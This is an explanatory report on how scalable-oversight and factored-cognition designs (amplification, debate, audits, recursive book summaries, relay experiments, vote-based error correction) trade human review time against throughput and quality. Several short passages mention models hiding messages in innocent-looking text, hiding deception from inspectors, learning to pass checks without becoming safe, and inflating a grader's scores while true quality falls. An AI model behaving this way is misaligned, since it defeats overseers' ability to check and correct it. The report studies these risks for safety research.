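# The throughput cost of human oversight in factored-cognition and scalable-oversight designs

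## How these designs work and where people enter

Scalable oversight is a family of methods people use, usually with AI help, to supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Several of these methods break a hard task into small pieces, give the pieces to AI models and have people check the results. Models write much faster than people read, so a system that waits for people's checks finishes less work than its models could alone. Breaking up the task can also make the result worse.

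In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training AI systems with a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused instead on supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. A method can therefore address Amodei's problem of scarce human time without addressing Bowman's problem of limited human ability, or vice versa. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system under supervision. Google DeepMind pursues much the same aim under the name "amplified oversight" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

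### Too much to read, and too hard to judge

The shortage of human time is clearest in software development. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain. It expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

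*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer aimed to double output per engineer. Output nearly doubled after ten months, and the number of changes each reviewer had to handle doubled. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), developers at a large multinational said that the number and size of AI-assisted changes add to reviewers' burden, and that tired reviewers may look less closely or skip the review.

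People can also lack the ability to do or judge a task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by what a person can do with them. People can label pictures, so a model can learn that task by imitating them. They cannot steer a robot with unfamiliar controls through a backflip, but they can tell a good backflip from a bad one. On harder tasks, they cannot tell whether even a finished answer is right, because its flaw is too subtle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback.

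Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before models write things that experts cannot understand. The evidence from software fits that view, since the overloaded reviewers were professional developers working in their own field. But shortages of time and understanding also worsen each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people who judge long outputs under time pressure make mistakes, which training then builds into the model.

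### Splitting, distilling, debating, auditing

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small subtasks, each done by a worker who sees only a little context. The non-profit research group Ought set out the idea in a May 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each worker gets one question in a separate workspace and perhaps 15 minutes to work on it. The worker can take notes, answer the question, or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers in their own workspaces. The questions form a tree, and each answer goes back up to the worker who asked. If a question concerns something too long to paste in, such as a book, the worker passes along a pointer, a reference that others can open a little at a time.

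Ought planned to start with human workers, then train models on their recorded steps to take over the work. The speaker later wanted "factored cognition" to refer more narrowly to the research question of whether complex thinking can be divided into small, meaningful pieces. In this sense, a positive answer would not by itself make an AI system safe.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The comparison can be divided into which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost then divides into construction, maintenance and the disruption that building causes, and construction cost divides into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. At every level, somebody has to combine the answers, which requires both facts and judgments about which benefits count for more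 and which risks are acceptable.

The transit example comes from the paper that introduced iterated amplification, a form of training in which a person aided by copies of a model produces answers, and the model then learns to give those answers without help. The improved model becomes the person's new assistant, and the cycle repeats. The learning step is called distillation, which means training one model to reproduce directly what a slower process, such as a team of models and a person, produces. Ought explained in its talk why designers need distillation. A person with assistants works more slowly than a person alone, and each round of splitting adds a level to the tree, which becomes too large to run after a few rounds. Distillation replaces the whole tree with a single model's answer.

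Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue about an answer, and a person or weaker model judges which is right. In their example, one model proposes Alaska for a vacation and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and never sees the other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it is.

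Debate and factored cognition are closely related, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes, because both reduce a hard question to something a person can manage. Factored cognition requires someone to answer every part of the question, while the opponents in a debate pick out the one part on which they disagree.

An audit checks a model, or a chosen part of the outputs, rather than everything the model does. Audits are much older than AI, and Bodkin and colleagues propose a version for AI companies. Independent auditors would select a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain the work without AI help, much as a doctoral candidate defends a thesis. If they could not, work that depends on that research would stop.

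Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production. Estimates of how much these protocols would reduce throughput at full scale therefore have to come from experiments, arithmetic, and related practices such as code review.

### Why designers prefer small jobs

A single strong model could often do the whole task. Ought's talk gives the two main reasons some designers instead split it into small jobs for many weaker models.

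One argument for these designs is that people can understand a small step. Ordinary training rewards a model for its results without showing people how its reasoning develops. If a system instead consists of steps that people would individually endorse, a bad outcome can only result from a series of endorsed steps. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point.

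The other reason is isolation. A worker who knows only one question and the answers to its sub-questions, and who stops after 15 minutes, cannot build up hidden plans or knowledge. Workers communicate only through the written questions and answers, which a reviewer can read. Ought's speaker said that keeping these messages short reduces one class of possible security weaknesses, but left the best length to experiments and expected it to be at least slightly greater than in the talk's examples. The isolation argument assumes that workers do not hide messages in innocent-looking text, which may not hold for models.

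Distillation weakens both reasons, because the tree is discarded once a model has learned to reproduce its answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the person who split it up. They count this as an advantage, since a model that can treat a problem whole may be far more efficient. One reader of Ought's talk asked why anybody should bother with tiny steps if training keeps only the top-level question and answer. The objection is strong for questions that a small group of people could have answered directly, but weaker for harder questions, where splitting produces the answer the model learns from. Ought's remedy was to use interpretability tools to verify that the distilled model still does what the tree did.

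Factored cognition therefore refers to two quite different systems. One uses the tree only during training, while the other runs each new task through the whole tree. The argument for small, readable steps applies in full only to the second system, as does most of the work of checking the tree.

### Three places for a person

A person can give training signals, check each step while the system runs, or check finished work afterwards.

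People can provide the training signal, as they already do for today's models. Raters compare answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Debate and iterated amplification, as first proposed, also use people during training. Irving and colleagues observe that "human time is expensive" and suggest training a second model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. After training, the model can answer without a debate or a judge, so the human work done in training serves every later use. Each new model requires more of this work, and the work also recurs within a single training run. Christiano and colleagues train a model to imitate the person, and it needs constant updating because the answers it works with change as the assistant improves.

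In some designs, a person checks individual steps while the system runs. Shi and colleagues tested one such design, iterative subtask delegation, in which a model divides a question into subtasks, fills in the answers it is confident about and leaves the rest to a human rater, who can also edit what the model wrote. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed answers rather than supplying them. This kind of oversight takes human time at every checked step of every task, and any work that depends on a checked step must wait until the person finishes.

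Supervising individual steps also requires steps that a person can judge in isolation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, finds that the evidence for this kind of supervision comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that a person can check immediately. Steps in open-ended work by AI agents often have no such answer.

People can check finished work, as in code review, where a developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Reviewers have more work as output grows, and their load doubled in the study by He and colleagues. This work is still easier to manage than checking steps, because reviewers can do it in any order and divide it among themselves. If the organisation accepts the risk, they can read only a sample. However, reviewers find faults late. Bodkin and colleagues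 give the example of a flaw in AI research that ends up in a trained model, where the company can remove it only by training the model again.

Many proposals involve people at more than one of these places. Ought's later primer chapter, also called *Factored Cognition*, describes a spectrum from systems in which people directly supervise the reasoning steps to systems in which they supervise only the final results.

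### Throughput, latency and capability cost

Throughput is the amount of finished, accepted work per unit of time. Latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to acceptance. He and colleagues measured throughput as the number of pull requests a developer wrote in a month. They didn't count only merged pull requests, because merging also depends on the reviewers. The company itself did count merged ones, which is more informative about the cost of oversight because work isn't useful until someone accepts it. One of the study's measures of latency ran from the first saved piece of a change until the change was merged or closed.

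Throughput and latency can change separately. Ten reviewers who each clear six changes a day have a throughput of sixty a day, even if every change has waited a week for review. Ten more reviewers could double the throughput and shorten the queue, but they wouldn't make an hour-long review any faster.

Capability cost is the quality lost when models solve a problem in small, separate pieces and none considers it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once. This loss also matters for safety, because developers have a reason to drop a safe method if an unsafe one gives better answers. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that debate will produce models about as strong as those trained with no safety measures.

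### A tree of 781 nodes

Real tasks divide unevenly, as the transit comparison does, but a regular tree makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a task splits into five subtasks, that each of those splits into five more, and that the splitting goes on for four levels. Each question in the tree, together with its answer, is a node, and the number of nodes is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

The 625 nodes at the bottom do the elementary work, and the 156 above them split questions and combine the answers that come back. Suppose also that a person needs five minutes to check a node by reading its question and answer and deciding whether the answer is good enough. Checking all 781 nodes would then take 3,905 minutes of human time, or about 65 hours. The five-way split and the five minutes are both simplifying assumptions.

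## How splitting a task saves human time in training

Iterated amplification avoids most of those 65 hours. A person handles one node at a time, and only during training. Nobody works through the lower levels of the tree, because the model learned to answer those smaller questions in earlier rounds.

### The person, the model and the imitator

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model in training X. H reads a question and writes a subquestion, X answers it, and H uses the answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of exchanges, H writes a final answer. The combined system of H and several copies of X, written Amplifyᴴ(X), should answer better than X does alone. X then learns from the combined system's answers as it would learn from an expert's.

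X needs far more answers than a person could write, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to imitate H. H′ has less to learn than X, because it only picks subquestions and combines the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, every reply from X and H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records until it can predict H's subquestions and final answers.
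3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which produces a large set of questions with answers.
4. X trains on that set, so that it can give the answers directly.

Humans spend time only on recording the examples that H′ learns from. At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only simple questions. Once X has learned those answers, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X can handle, and X learns those answers too. Each round adds one level of splitting, however large the equivalent tree has become.

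The combined system doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so the method suits tasks that a human team could not do in parallel.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes another way to save human time. The model can take the person's role in a fixed share of cases, or whenever it is confident, and leave the uncertain cases to the person.

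H′ replaces the person, whereas distillation replaces the tree. Designers can have one without the other.

### Five toy tasks

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded program took the place of H. In each task, X received a set of facts and a question about them. In one task, the facts described a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question was where an item would be after the rule was applied many times. To find an item's position after eight applications, the program queried X for its position after four, then for where an item starting from there would be after four more. For a single application, the program looked up the correct answer instead of querying X.

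| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated applications of a rule | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all the points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
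| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Supervised learning, in which X trained on correct answers to the same questions, needed tens of millions of examples. Even the most demanding of the five tasks took 24,000 calls to the program, at least 400 times fewer. A person spending one minute on each would have needed 400 hours for the calls and more than 160,000 hours for ten million labelled answers.

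The saving in examples requires extra computation. To produce one training answer, the system had to run both X and H′ between three and ten times, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues ran this extra computation on a parallel machine, so training took no longer in wall-clock time. X also needed modestly more training steps than it did when trained on correct answers.

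No person took part in these experiments. In its announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI said that using a human would introduce complications, and that it planned to do so later. A program splits the same kind of question in the same way every time, which people do less consistently, and its rules are simple enough for H′ to learn from at most 24,000 examples. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, and say that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. They also say that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real problems at all. The 400-fold saving is good evidence that learning to split a task can take much less supervision than learning to solve it, but the figure applies only to tasks with a simple rule for splitting.

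### Twelve hours to read a book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used real people and timed them. The team trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages, whose summaries were condensed into about 20 at the next level.

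Paid labellers worked on single nodes of these trees. They wrote summaries for the model to imitate (demonstrations) and chose the better of two summaries the model had written (comparisons). A reward model learned from the comparisons to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored higher.

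A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over 1 more to write its summary. A demonstration for one task in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, less than a fiftieth of the time. For a passage at the bottom of the tree, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read it, 4 minutes to write a demonstration and 1.5 minutes to make a comparison. Labellers usually made three comparisons for each passage they read, so a comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice, against 6.5 for a demonstration. After about 10,000 demonstrations, adding comparisons also improved the model more than adding the same number of demonstrations.

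The project's labellers produced about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. Wu and colleagues estimate that the labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the same hours.

The factor of 50 compares the time per label, so it overstates how much human time splitting saves. If labellers had written every summary in one book's tree, the bottom level would have taken 200 × 6.5 = 1,300 minutes, or nearly 22 hours, and the upper levels at least three more hours. That is about twice the 13 hours needed to read and summarise the whole book. Splitting saved human time only because the model wrote the lower summaries and people labelled just a sample of the nodes.

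Models trained on only a small part of the tree, the opening passages of books and the first summary above them, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on entire trees. Further training on entire trees made the final model noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues could not establish why.

### Mistakes that nobody could see from above

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones, though they matched them for about 5% of the books. On a scale of 1 to 7, labellers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%.

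Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors from each level carried over to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage.

Labellers higher up the tree were unlikely to catch such a mistake. They judged each summary against the summaries directly below it without consulting the book, which also let them work quickly. They agreed less often when the summaries below were less coherent, so their labels probably became less reliable towards the top. Wu and colleagues think letting labellers consult the original text might have helped with the accumulating errors. Consulting it would also have used up some of the time that splitting saved.

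### The argument for a fixed cost

When people check every node in a tree, the human time needed grows sharply with each level. A fifth level would add 3,125 nodes to the five-way tree, and checking them at five minutes each would take another 260 hours. Amplification avoids this growth because a recorded example covers only one split, however deep the tree below it would be. If every new level needs its own set of examples, human time rises in proportion to the number of levels.

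Suppose H′ needs *n* examples and each takes *t* minutes. Training then takes *n* × *t* minutes of human time, however many questions the finished model answers. With 10,000 examples, as in the toy tasks, and ten minutes for each, that is 100,000 minutes. Checking all 781 nodes takes 3,905 minutes per question, so training takes less human time from the 26th question onwards. A realistic task might need a hundred times as many examples, which would raise the break-even point to about 2,560 questions, a number that a widely used model would still reach quickly.

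Extra caution also adds less human time in training than it would if H worked through the full tree. If H wanted three independent attempts at every subquestion, the full tree would branch 15 ways instead of five and grow from 781 nodes to 54,241. In training, H would read 15 answers instead of five for each recorded example, which takes roughly three times as long. Some proponents therefore expect careful oversight to multiply the human time spent on training by a constant, rather than by an amount that grows with the difficulty of the task.

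OpenAI described the intended result as a "totally automated system". The book summariser already summarises new books without people, because a model can fill every node of its tree. Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into a single model. Such a model would have had to take in a whole book at once, and they expected it to save little computation, since most of the computation went into the passages at the bottom of the tree. Distillation would also have removed the intermediate summaries, which help with oversight by letting a reader trace a doubtful claim back to the passage it came from.

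### When people have to come back

H has to keep working as long as X is changing, because H′ needs new examples of how H responds to X's latest answers. Wu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when summarizing books, because each round of training changed the lower-level summaries and left the model working at the upper levels from material unlike anything in its training. They trained the bottom level first, partly to avoid spending human time on summaries of poor summaries.

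A company that later trains a replacement model can reuse some of the old labels. Paul Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* gives the example of image classification, where the same labelled pictures can train many models. When a task has many possible answers, a judgment of one particular answer is harder to reuse because the next model will give different ones. Different models acting in a complex environment also encounter different situations, which need different training data. H's recorded examples are probably only partly reusable. A good way to split a transit question may remain good for years, but the way H combines the answers depends on what X got right.

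New kinds of task require further work. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions that interest the designers. They already had such a set for the toy tasks, but in a realistic setting the designers would have to build one.

The book experiment gives some reason to think that labels collected on one kind of book can help a model summarise another. Labellers skipped books without a narrative during training, yet the six non-fiction books in the test were all among the 11 with the best-rated summaries. But Wu and colleagues think fiction is harder to summarise, so this shows only that the training carried over to easier books. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* gives more general reasons to expect the need for human data to fall. Larger models learn a given task from fewer examples,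 high-quality data may matter only in the last rounds of training, and models could do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people. Even if each task needs less human data, the total could rise as companies train models for more tasks.

Safety checks during training also take human time. In one design in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a person, helped by the current model, inspects the model in training for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever its target changes. The inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, since a deceptive model might learn to hide it. If no model ever passes, the method cannot compete with less careful ones. Another design trains the model directly on the inspector's verdict. The model is then more likely to pass, but this could need significantly more oversight in total, and the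 model might learn to pass without becoming safe.

Finally, somebody may have to check the finished system's output. To evaluate their model's summaries, Wu and colleagues had two labellers read each of the 40 test books and write their own summaries. At 13 hours per reader per book, this took more than 1,000 hours. A developer can run such a test occasionally, but a user who needs the same assurance about every summary saves no time by having a model write it. Tracing claims through the tree is faster, but it helps little with omissions, because a missing theme leaves no claim to trace. The argument that the human time is fixed therefore holds for producing answers, but it doesn't cover the time spent verifying them.

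### Training signals in 2025 and 2026

Neither experiment reflects how companies train models today, but learned stand-ins for human judgment are older than both and still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that a model could learn Atari games and simulated robot movement from human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

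Many training signals now need no human judgment of individual answers. In mathematics and programming, developers use verifiable rewards, where a program grades each answer by running tests or comparing it with a known solution. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) cites the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

Models also grade some of the work that no program can check. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to generate the training data. Other developers give the grading model a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by people or models. Ye and Benton cite the 2025 model Kimi K2 as one example. People still write the principles and many of the tests and rubrics, but each can be reused for a very large number of answers.

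Ye and Benton tested how far a grading model can replace an expert on tasks that require judgment. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. Each had a grader of about its own strength, and a much stronger model stood in for the expert. Within a few hundred steps of training with the grader alone, the grader's scores were rising while the expert's fell. Even when stopped at its best point, this training had achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans.

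Fresh feedback from the expert during training worked much better. When Ye and Benton used it to retrain the grader, the research planner reached the full improvement with 10 times fewer expert judgments than direct expert grading would have needed. The story writer reached about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgments, but needed a third as many as direct grading to reach all of it. Rewriting the grader's instructions took even fewer judgments, 50 times fewer for stories and 30 times fewer for plans, but achieved only about 35% of the improvement. For plans, this was no better than leaving the instructions unchanged.

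When Ye and Benton trained the story grader on the expert's scores without the written comments, the expert's ratings started to drop within 200 steps of every update. Comments take longer to write than scores, so needing fewer judgments does not save an equal share of hours.

These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method and a model in place of the human expert, but they give some idea of how much human time training could require. Direct grading used on the order of 100,000 judgments. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read a 1,000-word research plan and comment on it, that many judgments would take 25,000 hours. A tenfold reduction would still leave 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, to train one model on one narrow task.

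Ye and Benton do not estimate what share of companies' training signals still comes from people. Their experiments suggest that models can take over most individual judgments, but that an expert has to keep correcting the grader during training. H′, the stand-in judge, needs updating for much the same reason, since the model in training keeps producing work unlike the examples H′ learned from.

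## What is lost when a task is split among weaker models

These savings in human time are worth having only if many small jobs can add up to a good answer.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that any problem people can solve could also be solved by splitting it into small jobs for workers who know little or nothing about the rest of the problem. Someone working on one part of a hard physics problem might not even know that it concerned physics. In ordinary division of labour, by contrast, everybody on a team usually knows what the team is making.

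Ought illustrates the difficulty with a question about what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Someone who has never heard of the subject can't learn enough in 15 minutes to answer it. Ought then imagines that this person has 100 assistants, each a copy of that person who also has 15 minutes, and that each assistant has 100 more. None of the copies knows the subject at the start, so the group would have to build up the physics in written answers short enough for another copy to absorb. Ought left open which tasks, if any, such a group would be unable to do.

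Some tasks split well, as factory work shows. These systems depend on the much stronger claim that every task they need to split can be split well, including every subtask that comes up. Success on one puzzle is no evidence for this claim if the puzzle was easy to split, and failure isn't decisive either, because the workers may have split the problem badly.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

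*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve problems in relays. Ben Goldhaber led it from September to November 2018, with input from Ought. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code so far, then passed them to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work.

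The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. One answer counted as wrong was off by only 0.00000001. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each. Lack of time therefore explains only part of the failure, though 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer.

The longest chain had 41 players, who each worked for ten minutes and together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. Their code still contained a single wrong line when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to find it in a problem of that size.

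One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that gave no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes just to read. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient than the usual way of working on such problems. They made no rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber also said he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software explained the result. A relay is also a poor model of a tree, because the players worked one after another on a shared document and nobody could send a subquestion to a helper and wait for the answer. The experiment is better evidence about what is lost in handing over unfinished work than about what is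 lost in splitting a task.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested arguments arranged as trees. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The employee supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second person who had read the review added quotations against each step. Judges never saw the full review. They saw one step at a time and estimated how likely its claim was to be true from the evidence shown. The method accepted an argument only if every step passed.

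Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, which had about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69% correctly. With one level, it classified 65% correctly, and Ought couldn't establish that the second level made a real difference. Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and two other choices lowered the accuracy for two-level arguments to 59% and 55%.

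The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other details in the review made their age clear, such as one character being a college graduate, but no short quotation contained enough of those details. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A paragraph can make it clear that the reviewer admired a film without the reviewer stating it in any one sentence.

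Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread, but every subclaim was about the film's politics or its release despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that people could see the film's artistry. The person rebutting the argument could use only quotations, so they could not point out that evidence was missing.

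Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle. It expected that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help. The claims were chosen to suit two-level trees, which makes the modest accuracy more discouraging. But judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so unclear instructions may have caused some of the errors that seem to come from splitting the task.

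### Wentworth's objection

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that such results were predictable. He called the tree of human-imitating workers behind iterated amplification "The Infinite Bureaucracy", and his argument has four premises:

1. The workers in the tree are people, or models trained to imitate people.
2. Organisations already try to split intellectual problems among people, with a lot of money at stake, and they do it poorly.
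3. They do it poorly mainly because coordinating work and defining how the parts fit together are hard, even when everyone means well. A tree of imitators would have the same difficulty.
4. A plan to make AI safe by splitting problems has to split every subproblem too. A single one that people cannot split without missing something crucial is enough to break the plan.

For the second premise, Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract. An engineer who agreed with him described teams in which the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and finding it required one person to understand both the laser and the algorithm.

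Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets split problems well. One critic objected that companies also benefit from hiring more people, which suggests they split intellectual work well enough. Wentworth replied that a group of 100 can match any individual by letting one member do the whole job. The relevant test for factored cognition is whether the group does as well when nobody does a large share of the work.

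Wentworth also cited a participant in the relay experiment, who told him that the notes were mostly useless and that one person would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem. He thought this basically matched Goldhaber and Evans's published account, but their account is more mixed. It describes three attempts at one problem in which players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer.

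The fourth premise is the most damaging to a design that must split everything. A designer could avoid the problem by giving an unsplittable subproblem to a stronger model, but reviewers would then have no small steps to check in the part of the task where they probably need them most.

### Persuasive messages that rise through the tree

Wentworth added that a large tree selects for persuasive answers. A worker near the bottom might ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a compelling but wrong argument. Each worker above has to decide what to pass on, and is more likely to pass on a persuasive message than a dull one, whether or not it is right.

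The danger grows with the size of the tree. If 1% of the bottom nodes produced such a message, the tree of 781 nodes would contain about six of them. A tree with ten levels of splitting would have 9,765,625 bottom nodes and nearly 98,000 such messages, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top, even if no worker had bad intentions.

Wentworth offered no measurements of this effect, and he said he would be a lot more optimistic if workers could run experiments. Several levels of readers may accept a wrong argument that sounds right, but a test can still refute it. The objection is therefore weaker for programming than for economic policy.

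### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted that evidence from human organisations applies to a tree of copies. In economic theory, most inefficiency in organisations and markets comes from participants who want different things. Employees, for instance, have an incentive to claim more credit than they deserve. Dai argued that most of this inefficiency should disappear if all the workers had the same aims.

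Wentworth answered that the startups of about 20 people where he had worked still had plenty of coordination problems, even though their staff broadly shared the same goals and didn't try to game the credit. He thought much of the difficulty came from a lack of information. Even honest colleagues struggle to work out which decision led to a good result, or how much a request will burden somebody else. Prices help with this, so they can be useful even among people with a common goal. He also thought that copies of people would keep some human habits, such as playing down evidence against their own answers.

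Dai replied that a tree has almost unlimited free labour for working out such costs, and he asked why shared aims and free labour together would not be enough. He was sceptical of these trees for other reasons, so his point was only that Wentworth had been too confident. Wentworth did accept another difference, which is that copies of one model need to develop a good working procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. He wanted researchers to test with people whether such procedures help.

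Neither had a controlled comparison. The startups are some evidence that shared aims don't remove coordination problems, but 20 people can't divide work as finely as thousands of copies could, and they have far less labour to spare for coordination. Experiments with models avoid part of this dispute because researchers can vary how a task is split and measure the result.

### Compounding errors and voting

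Suppose a task has *n* steps, each depending on the one before, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time completes 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. If all 781 nodes of the tree had to be right, the probability would be about 0.04%. The probability can be higher in real trees because a worker may notice that a subanswer makes no sense, but the errors that built up in the book summaries show that workers often don't.

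Repetition can repair many of these errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. To be cautious, they assume that all the wrong attempts agree on a single wrong answer. The probability that the right answer wins is then

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

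The formula follows from reversing every vote in a sequence that the right answer wins by *k* votes, which gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one, whatever its length, so this ratio is also the odds that the right answer wins the vote.

When *p* is 99% and the required lead is two votes, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,800. The 100-step task then succeeds 99% of the time and needs about twice as many model calls. A lead of three would give the 781-node tree a 99.9% chance of no errors, with about 2,400 calls instead of 781.

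Repairing errors takes little work when the task is split. If a model worked through a million steps in one go with a 1% error rate per step, every attempt would contain about 10,000 errors, so rerunning the whole task would not help.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In the 2025 tests they cite, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost never with more.

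The MAKER system gives each model call a single move to work out. It discards badly formatted answers, since a model that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too, and takes a vote on the rest. MAKER completed a puzzle of over a million steps without an error, and relatively small models without special training in reasoning were sufficient.

The table uses the voting formula to roughly estimate the resources needed for a task of 1,048,575 steps that should succeed at least 95% of the time.

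| Accuracy of one attempt | Lead needed, in votes | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting therefore needs few votes for steps that a model nearly always gets right and many for steps it often gets wrong. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, more votes make the result worse. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model may share a misunderstanding. The system must also recognise when two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues could require identical moves, but ten sensible answers to a question about a transit system would all be worded differently.

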